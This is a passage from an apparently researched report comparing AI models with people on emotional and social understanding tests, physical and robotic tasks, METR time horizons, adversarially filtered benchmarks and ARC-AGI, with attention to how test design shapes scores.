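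Nobody tested people repeatedly on all four prompts in a family, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would have only a 21% chance of getting all 16 attempts right. The real figure is probably higher, because people's errors are likely to cluster too and they would get some practice.

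## Emotional and social understanding: written tests against watching people

On Humanity's First Exam, nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In tests of emotional and social understanding, models also do better with text than with perception. At the start of 2025, they were already beating the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence. In tests published in 2026, several models still did far worse than people when they had to listen to how someone was speaking.

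### Written tests of emotional intelligence

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar result for written questions about social situations.

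Every item describes a situation in words and offers a list of answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options range from cancelling the meeting to offering to talk another day.

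Nobody can ask Alfonso how he feels, so the test's answer key comes from appraisal theory, which links each emotion to how a person judges a situation. The key for the question about the crying colleague comes from a theory of conflict management, and experts chose the best answers for one of the other tests. A high score therefore means agreement with experts and published theories. Language models are trained on large amounts of text and may reproduce those theories better than most people can.

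The human average of 56% can also shift. It was 62% when Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them in short versions, to new groups of British and American adults. Two of the five tests ask what the test-taker would personally think or do at work. Someone who tends to blame themselves after criticism, and honestly reports it, loses marks even if they know a healthier response. The models' lead was largest on these two tests, at 30 percentage points each, compared with 18 to 26 points on the others. Part of the lead may therefore come from comparing people's habits with models' knowledge.

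Memorised answers are probably not the main explanation. The full item lists for three of the tests are public, but the models did at least as well on a test whose items are under copyright. Items that people found easy tended to be easier for the models too (correlation 0.46). Kelly and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Humanity's First Exam, for which they had selected questions that models fail.

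In a second experiment, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. On average, people found them about as hard as the originals, but scores on some tests changed by more than 20 percentage points, even though the format and purpose stayed the same. People scored 93% on the new version of one test, compared with 69% on the original, and 47% on the new version of another, compared with 68% on the original.

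The two workplace tests belong to a set of four, which also includes a test of recognising emotions from nonverbal cues. Schlegel and colleagues did not use that test, so the 81% average covers reasoning about emotions that someone has described, but not noticing them.

### One scene, described and filmed

A written item might read: "Maya stayed up late to finish slides for her colleague Tom. He glances at them, says 'Great, thanks' and goes back to his email. What is Maya most likely to feel?" The options are relief, disappointment, pride, guilt and fear.

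A three-second clip of the same moment shows three people at a table, one of them laughing at a phone. A woman turns her laptop towards the man beside her. He glances at it, says two words in a flat voice and turns away, and her smile fades.

To answer the same question from the clip, a viewer has to ignore the person with the phone, guess that the laptop shows the woman's own work, hear that the man's thanks were half-hearted, and connect her fading smile with his reaction. Whoever wrote the test item has already done all of this by picking out the two people who matter, naming the event and putting the cues into words. Even the verb "glances" signals that Tom paid little attention. The writer also added that Maya stayed up late, which the clip could not show.

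A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model answers a share w of written items correctly. It forms an accurate description of a clip with probability d, and otherwise guesses among five options. Then:

score on clips = d × w + (1 − d) × 0.2

If w is 81% and d is 60%, the model scores 57% on clips. Its score falls by 24 points because it often misreads the scene, although its knowledge of emotions has not changed.

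Ranking these two versions by human completion time would get their difficulty for AI models backwards. Some written scenarios in the emotional intelligence tests are more than 100 words long and take about half a minute to read, while the clip lasts three seconds.

### Predicting how people rate a clip

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (2025), Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared models that process video clips with models that process written descriptions of the same clips. The 250 clips each showed three seconds of everyday social action. For each clip, at least ten people had rated each feature, such as how much the people in it were communicating or acting together, and how pleasant the scene was. The raters agreed closely.

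The researchers ran the clips through 348 image models and eight video models and recorded the numbers each model used internally to represent them, rather than asking the models what was happening. Using 200 of the clips, they fitted a linear formula to predict the human ratings from those numbers, then tested it on the other 50. For the language models, 150 people described the clips in single sentences, and the researchers applied the same method to the models' representations of those sentences.

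For every social and action rating, the best predictor was a language model given the human descriptions, although the study included far more image models. Image models were best at predicting spatial ratings, such as how close together people were. Shuffling the words of the descriptions made little difference to most predictions, but removing the nouns or the verbs usually made them worse. Much of the useful information was therefore in the words the describers chose. If a describer wrote "talking", for example, a model would have little left to work out about whether the people were communicating.

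This is good evidence that a description makes social judgments easier to predict, but weaker evidence of what AI can recognise. The models were mostly small and old, including GPT-2, and a linear formula may miss information that a model could use to answer a question. Garcia and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked people to describe "actions and interactions", which may have favoured the language models.

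The news coverage went further. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Falls Short in Interpreting Social Interactions, Study Shows* (2025) reported that people are better than AI at understanding or describing social interactions, although no model in the study had to describe anything. Leyla Isik, who led the research, concludes in Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* that AI systems can't yet recognise what people are doing. Garcia and Isik (2025) got a more favourable result with a different measure. In *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, they collected more than 56,000 judgments about which of several clips was the odd one out, and found that these judgments aligned with the representations in deep neural networks.

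### Speech: the same words in a different tone

Speech allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the words the same and change only the voice. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) recorded single remarks in two contrasting tones, such as angry and sad. The model heard one recording and chose which of two replies suited it. In a harder version, the model heard a whole conversation in which the user became frustrated, and the right reply depended on when and why that happened.

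*EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmoSBench, in which models grade the emotional intelligence of spoken replies on a scale of 1 to 4. The table gives both studies' results for people and for the best general-purpose model.

| Test | Guessing | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a single remark | 50% | 63% (median) | 65.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Reply in a conversation | 50% | 90% (median) | 54.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
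| EmoSBench | 26.4% | 86.0% | 54.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

EmoSBench has ten parts, and the gap between GPT-4o-Audio and people is much smaller where the words of the conversation help. On replies that depended on linking an emotion to something mentioned earlier, the model's grades matched the key 76.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for people, a gap of 9 points. On replies that depended on basic cues in the voice, the model's grades matched 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for people, a gap of 46 points.

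The human scores on EmoSBench may be somewhat inflated. A language model wrote the replies and originally graded them, and five experts then picked samples for the test partly because annotators agreed about them. This selection removed many of the cases where people would have disagreed with the answer key.

### Video: who is speaking to whom

Newer models scored very differently on two video benchmarks. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about what people felt, what they needed and how someone should respond in 630 recorded social episodes. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.7%, the highest of 17 models. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell who is speaking, to whom, and how this changes during a clip. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 66.4% on the main tasks. Neither paper includes a human score in its main results, so we don't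 know how these models compare with people.

The wording of the questions may explain part of PsycheMME's higher scores. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 64.0% from the written question alone and 76.5% with the recording as well. If a question asks how a friend should respond to someone's disappointment, its writer has already identified the emotion. A video benchmark can therefore provide much of the same help as a written vignette.

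The way the researchers built PsycheMME may also have favoured models. One AI system proposed each question and its answer, and another tried to answer the question from the video without seeing the proposed answer. The researchers discarded questions that still failed the checks after two rounds of revision, and five people with a background in psychology all had to approve the rest. This is a sensible way to remove unclear questions, but unlike adversarial filtering, which removes questions that models can answer, it also tends to remove questions that current models cannot answer.

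MSIU-Bench's questions come from existing records of who spoke to whom, so the low scores do not result from choosing clips that models had failed. Some of the videos come from cameras that people wore during everyday activities, and others show groups playing a game in which players try to identify the liars. Gemini 4 Argon correctly identified the person a speaker had mentioned about 83% of the time, but scored only 46.9% on following changes in a conversation. When a speaker switched from addressing the camera wearer to addressing someone else, the model identified the change only 13.7% of the time. It also tended to answer that the wearer was involved even when they were not, making this error in 101 of 150 such cases.

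A written vignette would normally state these simple facts about a scene outright. A reader of "Tom turned from Maya to Priya and said" doesn't have to work out who is talking to whom.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026) tested emotion more directly. GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% on the emotions people expressed in a single video and 67.0% on the emotions a video evoked in its viewers. The best scores fell to about 55% when models had to compare two videos.

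### Do people agree about emotions?

A test can't show that models are worse than people if people don't agree on the answers. This is a serious problem for the single remarks in Miller and colleagues' study. The seven students who judged them scored between 54% and 72%. Each student judged only 50 remarks, so the lowest score can't be distinguished from guessing. One of the researchers scored 100%, but on only 25 remarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3%, about the same as a typical listener, so this part of the study shows no clear gap between models and people.

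*ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which compares voices on qualities such as emphasis and style, shows how much the gap between models and people can depend on how far human listeners agree with each other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 17.7 points below people on average but 3.8 points above them at judging speakers' ages, the quality on which listeners agreed least.

All five people who judged the conversations scored between 87.5% and 94%, while every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so disagreement among people does not explain these results. The extra context seems to have helped people, who could hear the speaker's voice change instead of having to classify a single remark, but it did not help the models.

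### Faces and feelings

Psychologists also dispute how much a face reveals. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) cites a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and others on the difficulty of inferring emotions from facial movements. People smile out of politeness and frown when concentrating. If annotators label a frowning person "angry", a model that gives a different label may be right.

This objection applies to any test that claims to measure what someone in a video really feels. It is weaker when the question is how a scene appears to other people, as in the Johns Hopkins ratings, or whom a speaker is addressing, which observers can usually tell. Miller and colleagues mostly used synthetic voices, which have no real feeling to identify, so their answer key records the emotion the speech software was set to convey. They found a very similar pattern of successes and failures when they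 used recordings of people instead.

Written tests still require someone to interpret the cues, but the test writer does it before the test-taker sees them. In the scene with Maya, a fading smile could mean disappointment, tiredness or a sudden thought about something else. The description "Maya's face fell" rules out most of those possibilities.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The Johns Hopkins study is a poor guide to current systems, and other models have since outperformed those in the speech tests. None of the speech and video tests with full results described here included GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so the gap could be smaller today.

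In the speech study, the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on single remarks (65.3% vs. 60.1%) but slightly lower on conversations (51.6% vs. 54.5%). *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which included the later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, still found models weak at naming an emotion from a voice, particularly when they had many similar labels to choose from.

Targeted training has produced larger gains. Du and colleagues trained four small models on examples from their benchmark, and scores on the main tasks rose by 25 to 31 points. The best model reached 63.0%, close to Gemini 4 Argon's score. But its score for matching remarks to the people who made them rose by only about six points. Most of the gains came on other tasks, such as following changes in who was taking part.

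Wang and colleagues trained a small model that scored 83.8% on EmoSBench, almost as high as people. On 531 examples from real YouTube conversations, it scored 62.9%. The score of the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also fell, from 54.0% to 43.3%. Some of what the trained model learned carried over to real speech, but its lead over Gemini shrank by about a third when the examples no longer resembled its training data.

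### Recognising, responding and feeling

Recognising an emotion and responding well to it are separate skills, and Miller and colleagues tested them separately. They asked models to name the emotion in a recording, and then to choose a reply when told the emotion in text. The strongest Gemini models chose replies well once they knew the emotion. But even on single remarks where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had to work from the recording alone. The simple formula for Maya's clip is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that a model that has understood the scene will do as well as it does on a written item.

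The same model's score rose from 65.3% to 91.0% when it was given recordings of both versions of a remark and had to match them with the two replies. It could evidently distinguish the tones, but often failed to use the tone when it was given only one recording, which is all a listener gets in ordinary conversation.

Models can also respond badly for reasons unrelated to hearing. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) examined 190 replies from Google's Gemini Audio in various situations and found 67 failures. In 43.3% of the failures, the model overlooked the user's tone. In the rest, it made other mistakes, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted or giving a stock answer.

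Deciding when to respond was especially difficult for the models. The best model correctly answered only 66.7% of PsycheMME's questions about whether someone should speak, wait, listen or stay out of a situation. Another AI model then checked the explanations given for correct answers. It rated about half of those on timing as weakly supported or contradicted by the recording, compared with under 8% for other single-choice questions.

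The answer format also affects which model scores higher. On multiple-choice questions about what a person needed, Gemini 3.6 Flash did better than Claude Opus 5. On 35 open questions of the same kind, Claude earned full marks 68.6% of the time and Gemini 28.6%. Multiple-choice questions list possible interpretations of the scene, and a model that can pick the right one may not be able to produce it unaided.

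None of these results is evidence about whether a model feels anything. Schlegel and colleagues limit their claim to cognitive empathy, meaning accurate reasoning about emotions, and say their findings do not address the ability to share someone's feelings. A person can work out that Alfonso is relieved without sharing his relief, and so can a model. A low score would not be evidence that a model has no feelings either, since a person who misjudges a stranger's tone of voice still has feelings.

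## Physical and situational tasks: kitchens, robots and knowing the context

Someone watching the clip of Maya and Tom has to work out what matters before answering any question about it. In practical work, people have to do the same and then act. Situational competence is the ability to use your surroundings and what you already know about a place to see what needs doing. It can be physical, like finding the mugs in an unfamiliar kitchen, or organisational, like knowing which of a company's programs is probably causing an error.

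Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* gives the example of a robot cooking dinner. The robot would have to know whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf, that Hector will be extra hungry after a workout, and that Aunt Barbara's visit rules out gluten and dairy. A recipe contains none of this, but someone who lives in the house may know all of it without thinking.

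### Coffee in an unfamiliar flat

In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The figure appears to come from an informal experiment with one cup of coffee and no robot, which the blogger philh describes in *can claude teach me to make coffee*. Starting inside the front door of a London flat, philh sent Claude photos and followed its instructions.

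Claude did get the coffee made, but it first sent Phil into three wrong rooms. In the kitchen, it mistook a saucepan for a kettle and a Thermos mug for a French press, and chose cocoa powder instead of the instant coffee next to it. The flat had a kettle on a counter that none of the photos showed, but Claude never asked for a view of the whole kitchen and eventually settled for boiling water in the saucepan. Phil thought the most interesting part of the result was that Claude kept trying to use what it had already seen instead of looking around.

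A commenter counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in a strange house. The rest of the calculation is the one METR used for Tesla's disengagements:

average time between mistakes = 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 minutes

50% time horizon = 2.3 × ln 2 ≈ 1.6 minutes

The commenter called the data "extremely bad" and gave a 95% confidence interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes. This range is too narrow, because it assumes the seven minutes and the three mistakes are correct. Counting only one serious mistake would give a horizon of 4.9 minutes, and counting five would give about one minute. The experiment is still good evidence against a horizon of 20 minutes, since a model with that horizon would make three such mistakes in seven minutes only about 0.2% of the time.

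Other readers tried newer models in their own homes. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one arguable slip, though the kitchen in that home was next to the entrance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly for another reader. One of them suggested telling the espresso machine's owner that it was broken, when in fact the model had pointed out the wrong button.

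Making one good cup of coffee is weak evidence that a model has improved. A model with a horizon of 1.6 minutes would still work for seven minutes without a serious mistake about 5% of the time, and some kitchens are easier than others.

### Butter-Bench: a robot with no arms

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Andon Labs, a company that studies AI models in practical jobs. In many robots, a language model plans what to do, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and instructions into arm and hand movements. The researchers wanted to test only the planning, so they chose a wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms.

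The language model received photos and a map and chose one action at a time, such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, waiting or sending a message. Its job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Each model attempted the whole job five times and also attempted five tasks that each tested one part of it. Three people who knew neither the tasks nor the layout controlled the same robot through a web page, with the same tools.

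| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 40% | 27% | 100% |
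| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Each model made only 30 attempts, so one attempt changes a score by 3.3 percentage points and the order of the leading models means little. The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

The models did worst on the two tasks that depended most on understanding what people were doing. In one, the person who had asked for the butter was no longer at the place marked on the map. The robot only had to notice this and then ask or keep looking, but no model did so in 30 attempts. In the other, the robot had to wait for someone to take the butter. Grok 4 announced that it had arrived but sent the robot back to its charging dock six seconds later.

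Some of the scores are misleading. On the package task, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag it was, but became disoriented while trying to get a better view and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues counted this as a failure, although they note that looking for more information is often better than guessing. Opus 4.1 also scored 60% on planning a route, but the researchers attribute this to luck. The models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls, and the failed attempts sometimes left the robot drifting around the corner it needed to turn.

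### General models in control of a humanoid

The models in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old, and newer ones can control much more complicated robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a scene with a new room, lighting and layout.

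GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. In 90 attempts to load the dishwasher, all the models together put only five dishes in the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

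Most people would find the dishwasher far easier than the abacus, so this is another example of Moravec's paradox. Once a model has worked out a sum, it only has to slide beads that keep their shape and stay on their rods, whereas laundry folds and slips when a hand grips it.

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that models controlling real robots also tend to do well at simple grasping and placing but much worse with tools, flexible objects and complicated contact. It describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model was also the first to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by earlier models.

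Robot systems have recently improved quickly on several tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed specifically to control robots.

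### A rehearsed job in a car factory

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model, which achieved a much higher success rate in a factory trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apptronik humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports a success rate of 96%. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands.

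Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they took. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 trials or 960 in 1,000. What counts as one success also matters. If the 96% applies to each bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time.

The same VLA model was less reliable at some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks.

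Small changes to a task can greatly affect how often a robot succeeds. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous generation of Gemini Robotics, using a humanoid's hands, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. One likely reason is that the robot has to line up the thread only when screwing a bulb in.

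### Why the factory score is so much higher

Practice is one reason. According to Apptronik's chief executive, a few weeks of further training greatly improved the model's performance, which then dropped only slightly on the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Robots often learn a job from demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings.

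This method can work even on tasks that look very difficult. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, apparently by using more demonstrations.

A robot also needs much less situational competence in the factory, because people decide beforehand which parts matter, which bins hold them and where each one should go. Someone making coffee in a strange flat has to work these things out along the way. The answers will be different in the next flat, and a robot can't practise in every home as it can practise picking up brackets hundreds of times in a factory.

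The simulated humanoid test falls in between. Its models were given the goal of each task and five chances to practise, but then had to work in new rooms. The test also averages ten tasks, including two that almost always ended in failure, while the factory score covers only one. A company planning a trial in a working factory is likely to choose a job it expects the robot to manage. The gap between 96% and 61% therefore reflects differences in practice, surroundings and choice of tasks, as well as in the AI systems. Weeks of training on one washing machine might give Astra a high laundry score too, but that score would be weak evidence of how well it could do other people's laundry.

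### Five minutes for one engineer, 81 for another

In office work, much of what a person needs to know is not visible. An engineer who maintains a program knows why the code is written the way it is, which parts tend to break and how to test a change. Someone new to the project has to learn all this first.

Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to do the same work on METR's own code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

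The same fix could therefore count as a five-minute task or an 81-minute task. For a model with a time horizon of one hour, METR's formula (with the usual slope of 0.6) predicts a 90% chance of success at five minutes and 44% at 81 minutes. AI agents did worse on METR's code problems than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. This makes sense because the agents, like the contractors, were new to the code.

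A one-hour horizon measured in contractors' time corresponds to only about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. An employee who reads that a model can do hour-long tasks will probably imagine an hour of their own work, which might take an outsider 5 to 18 hours.

The maintainers may also have been better programmers, so the ratio cannot be attributed to context alone. In the note for METR, Kwa says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR usually timed. Timing the same contractors again after a few months on the project would separate the effect of context from that of skill. The problems were also few and came from a single organisation, so the ratio could be very different elsewhere.

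The choice of whom to time can change how fast models appear to improve. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. The benchmark's human times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and on the easiest repairs they were especially low compared with the times of METR's contractors. Kwa and colleagues think this made weaker models' horizons look too short, and so exaggerated later progress.

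### Separating the model from everything around it

A robot can fail because the model made a bad plan, because the controls or hardware couldn't carry out a good one, or because nobody supplied a fact it needed. The best check is to have people do the task with the same equipment. In Butter-Bench, people averaged 95%, so the robot and its tools were good enough for most of the work. The task of waiting for confirmation is an exception, because Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that their messaging system caused difficulties even for people. The paper gives the human score on this task as 67% in one place and 50% in another.

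One of the robot's failures came from missing information. Models tried to drive it down stairs until the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that it had wheels. Other failures came from poor vision and imprecise control. Models confused stairs with ramps, and one model that was trying to warn the researchers about some stairs moved closer to take a photo and drove the robot over the edge.

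Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini ER 1.5, a model specially trained for robotics, to see whether that training would help. The model scored 27%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its response times suggest that Google may have built it from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the lower score is not good evidence that the training was useless.

The coffee experiment eliminated hardware problems by using a person's hands, but it didn't test how well a person in Claude's place could give directions from a few still photos. One commenter, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, once needed 20 minutes to discover that a network cable was missing, even with voice and video. The difficulty of guiding someone remotely may therefore explain some of Claude's trouble, but it doesn't explain why Claude mistook cocoa for coffee.

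In the simulated humanoid test, motors don't wear out and cameras don't slip, but each model has to write its own control code, so the scores reflect both planning and control. Success with the conveyor part shows that the robot can grasp and place some objects accurately. Every model failed the laundry task, but the scores alone can't show whether the models lack skill or the simulated hands are bad at holding cloth.

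Anthropic tested language models on similar robot-arm tasks with different controls. When the models controlled the arm at a low level, newer ones were better at reaching and grasping objects but completed the whole task at most 5.5% of the time. They succeeded more often when they could pass instructions to a vision-language-action (VLA) model that could already move the arm. Poor control of movement must therefore have caused many of the failures, even when the language model had chosen a sensible goal.

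In another experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to program a robot to fetch a beach ball on its own. Claude got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to bring the ball back, and volunteers with little robotics experience failed in the same way. A more experienced researcher then succeeded, which showed that the hardware was capable of the task, something a comparison with the volunteers alone would have left in doubt.

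METR's code comparison shows how much unfamiliarity slows people down, but it doesn't measure the effect on models. Researchers could measure that by comparing a model's success rate with and without the maintainers' notes and past discussions. If this material made little difference, the problem would lie in the model's ability to use context, and better access to company records would not fix it.

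## Tests made of tasks that people find easy and models fail: ARC-AGI and SimpleBench

Some benchmark designers look for tasks that people find easy and models fail. They either try many questions on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong, or start from a theory of which abilities models lack and write tasks that require them. Both methods produce low scores, but the scores mean different things.

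### Adversarial filtering

*SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering to fix a flaw in tests of common sense. In its test, a model reads the start of a description and chooses the most plausible ending. Wrong answers in such tests often had a telltale length or choice of words, so a simple program could score well without understanding the description.

*HellaSwag* (2019), a harder successor, used the method as follows:

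1. A language model writes far more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. The researchers split the questions at random into two parts and train several classifiers on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with others that are harder to spot.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until further rounds make little difference.
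5. People read the results and remove any machine-written endings that seem realistic.

The last step is essential because the classifiers make the most errors on endings that are as good as the real one, so the filter tends to select questions with two right answers.

Later tests applied the filter to whole questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They created it because models scored over 90% on popular tests, leaving little room to compare them. Experts submitted questions, and the organisers rejected those that leading models could answer. Most people could not answer the remaining questions either. Filtering makes a test hard for models, but keeping it easy for people requires a separate human check, like the last step in building *HellaSwag*.

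### From 98% to 0% and back to 50%

Suppose a model answers 98% of 10,000 easy questions correctly, and a researcher builds a new test from the 200 it got wrong. The model scores 0% on the new test, and anyone who sees only that score will think it cannot answer easy questions.

Now suppose the model always gets 100 of those questions wrong, while the other 100 were one-off slips. The slips came from the 9,900 questions that it can normally answer, so its slip rate is about 1%. If the researcher runs the new test again, the expected score is:

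(100 × 0 + 100 × 0.99) / 200 = 49.5%

The score has risen by almost 50 points, but the model hasn't changed and would still score 98% on all 10,000 questions. Statisticians call this rise regression to the mean, and it affects any test made of items chosen because of a single bad result.

Comparisons between models become misleading too. A second model that is also right 98% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes would score about 98% on the 200 questions and look far better than the first, although the two are equally accurate.

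The researcher could remove nearly all the slips by keeping only questions that the model misses three times in a row. A question that the model slips on 1% of the time would have a one in a million chance of being kept. The test would then consist of about 100 real weaknesses, and the score would stay near zero until the model improved. But readers couldn't tell that these weaknesses affect only 1% of easy questions unless the researcher also reported how many questions the filter removed.

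### ARC-AGI: puzzles based on a theory

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it performs a particular task. A system can do well on a familiar task by memorising patterns from huge amounts of data. He therefore built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which every puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples to show it.

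Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain several closed outlines, and the second might show the largest one filled in red. The puzzles use no words and rely only on basic ideas about objects and shapes.

Such a theory predicts how models will do on a whole kind of task. Repeated failure supports it, and if models start to succeed, researchers can ask what changed. By contrast, adversarially filtered questions may have nothing in common except that certain models once got them wrong.

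The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The human times in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The newest scores, all for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, come from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026.

| Version | Time a person needs | Early score | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 30 seconds | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% |
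| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 5 minutes | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | About 8 minutes | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

Only the first version consists of tasks that take people seconds. People can still solve every task in the later versions, but they need 10 to 16 times as long.

### Versions 1 and 2

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. Training larger language models on more data improved their scores on most other tests but did little to raise their scores on these puzzles. In the 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). One successful technique was test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains itself on the puzzle it is trying to solve. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, then made further progress.

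ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. More than 400 untrained people tried them, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts.

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2 and 98% for ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critical forum post, points out that these figures measure different things. The 98% is the score of one person who tried all 100 private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The 100% is a group's score, and it follows from the rule that each puzzle had to be solved by someone. The post estimates that a single person would average about 53% on ARC-AGI-2, and another published estimate is 60%, so people evidently find many of these puzzles hard.

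The best models passed that average in 2026. ARC Prize reported that the top commercial model in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. The set used for such scores has 120 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so GPT-6.2's 95.8% amounts to about 115 of them.

The foundation itself doubts that all of this progress reflects an ability to handle new problems. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The official puzzles are private, but they resemble the public ones closely enough for such practice to help. As evidence of such practice, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning about a grid of numbers. The model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nothing in its instructions linked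 numbers to colours.

That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. It doesn't show how much this helped, because the public puzzles had been online for years and anyone who had read about them would know the colours.

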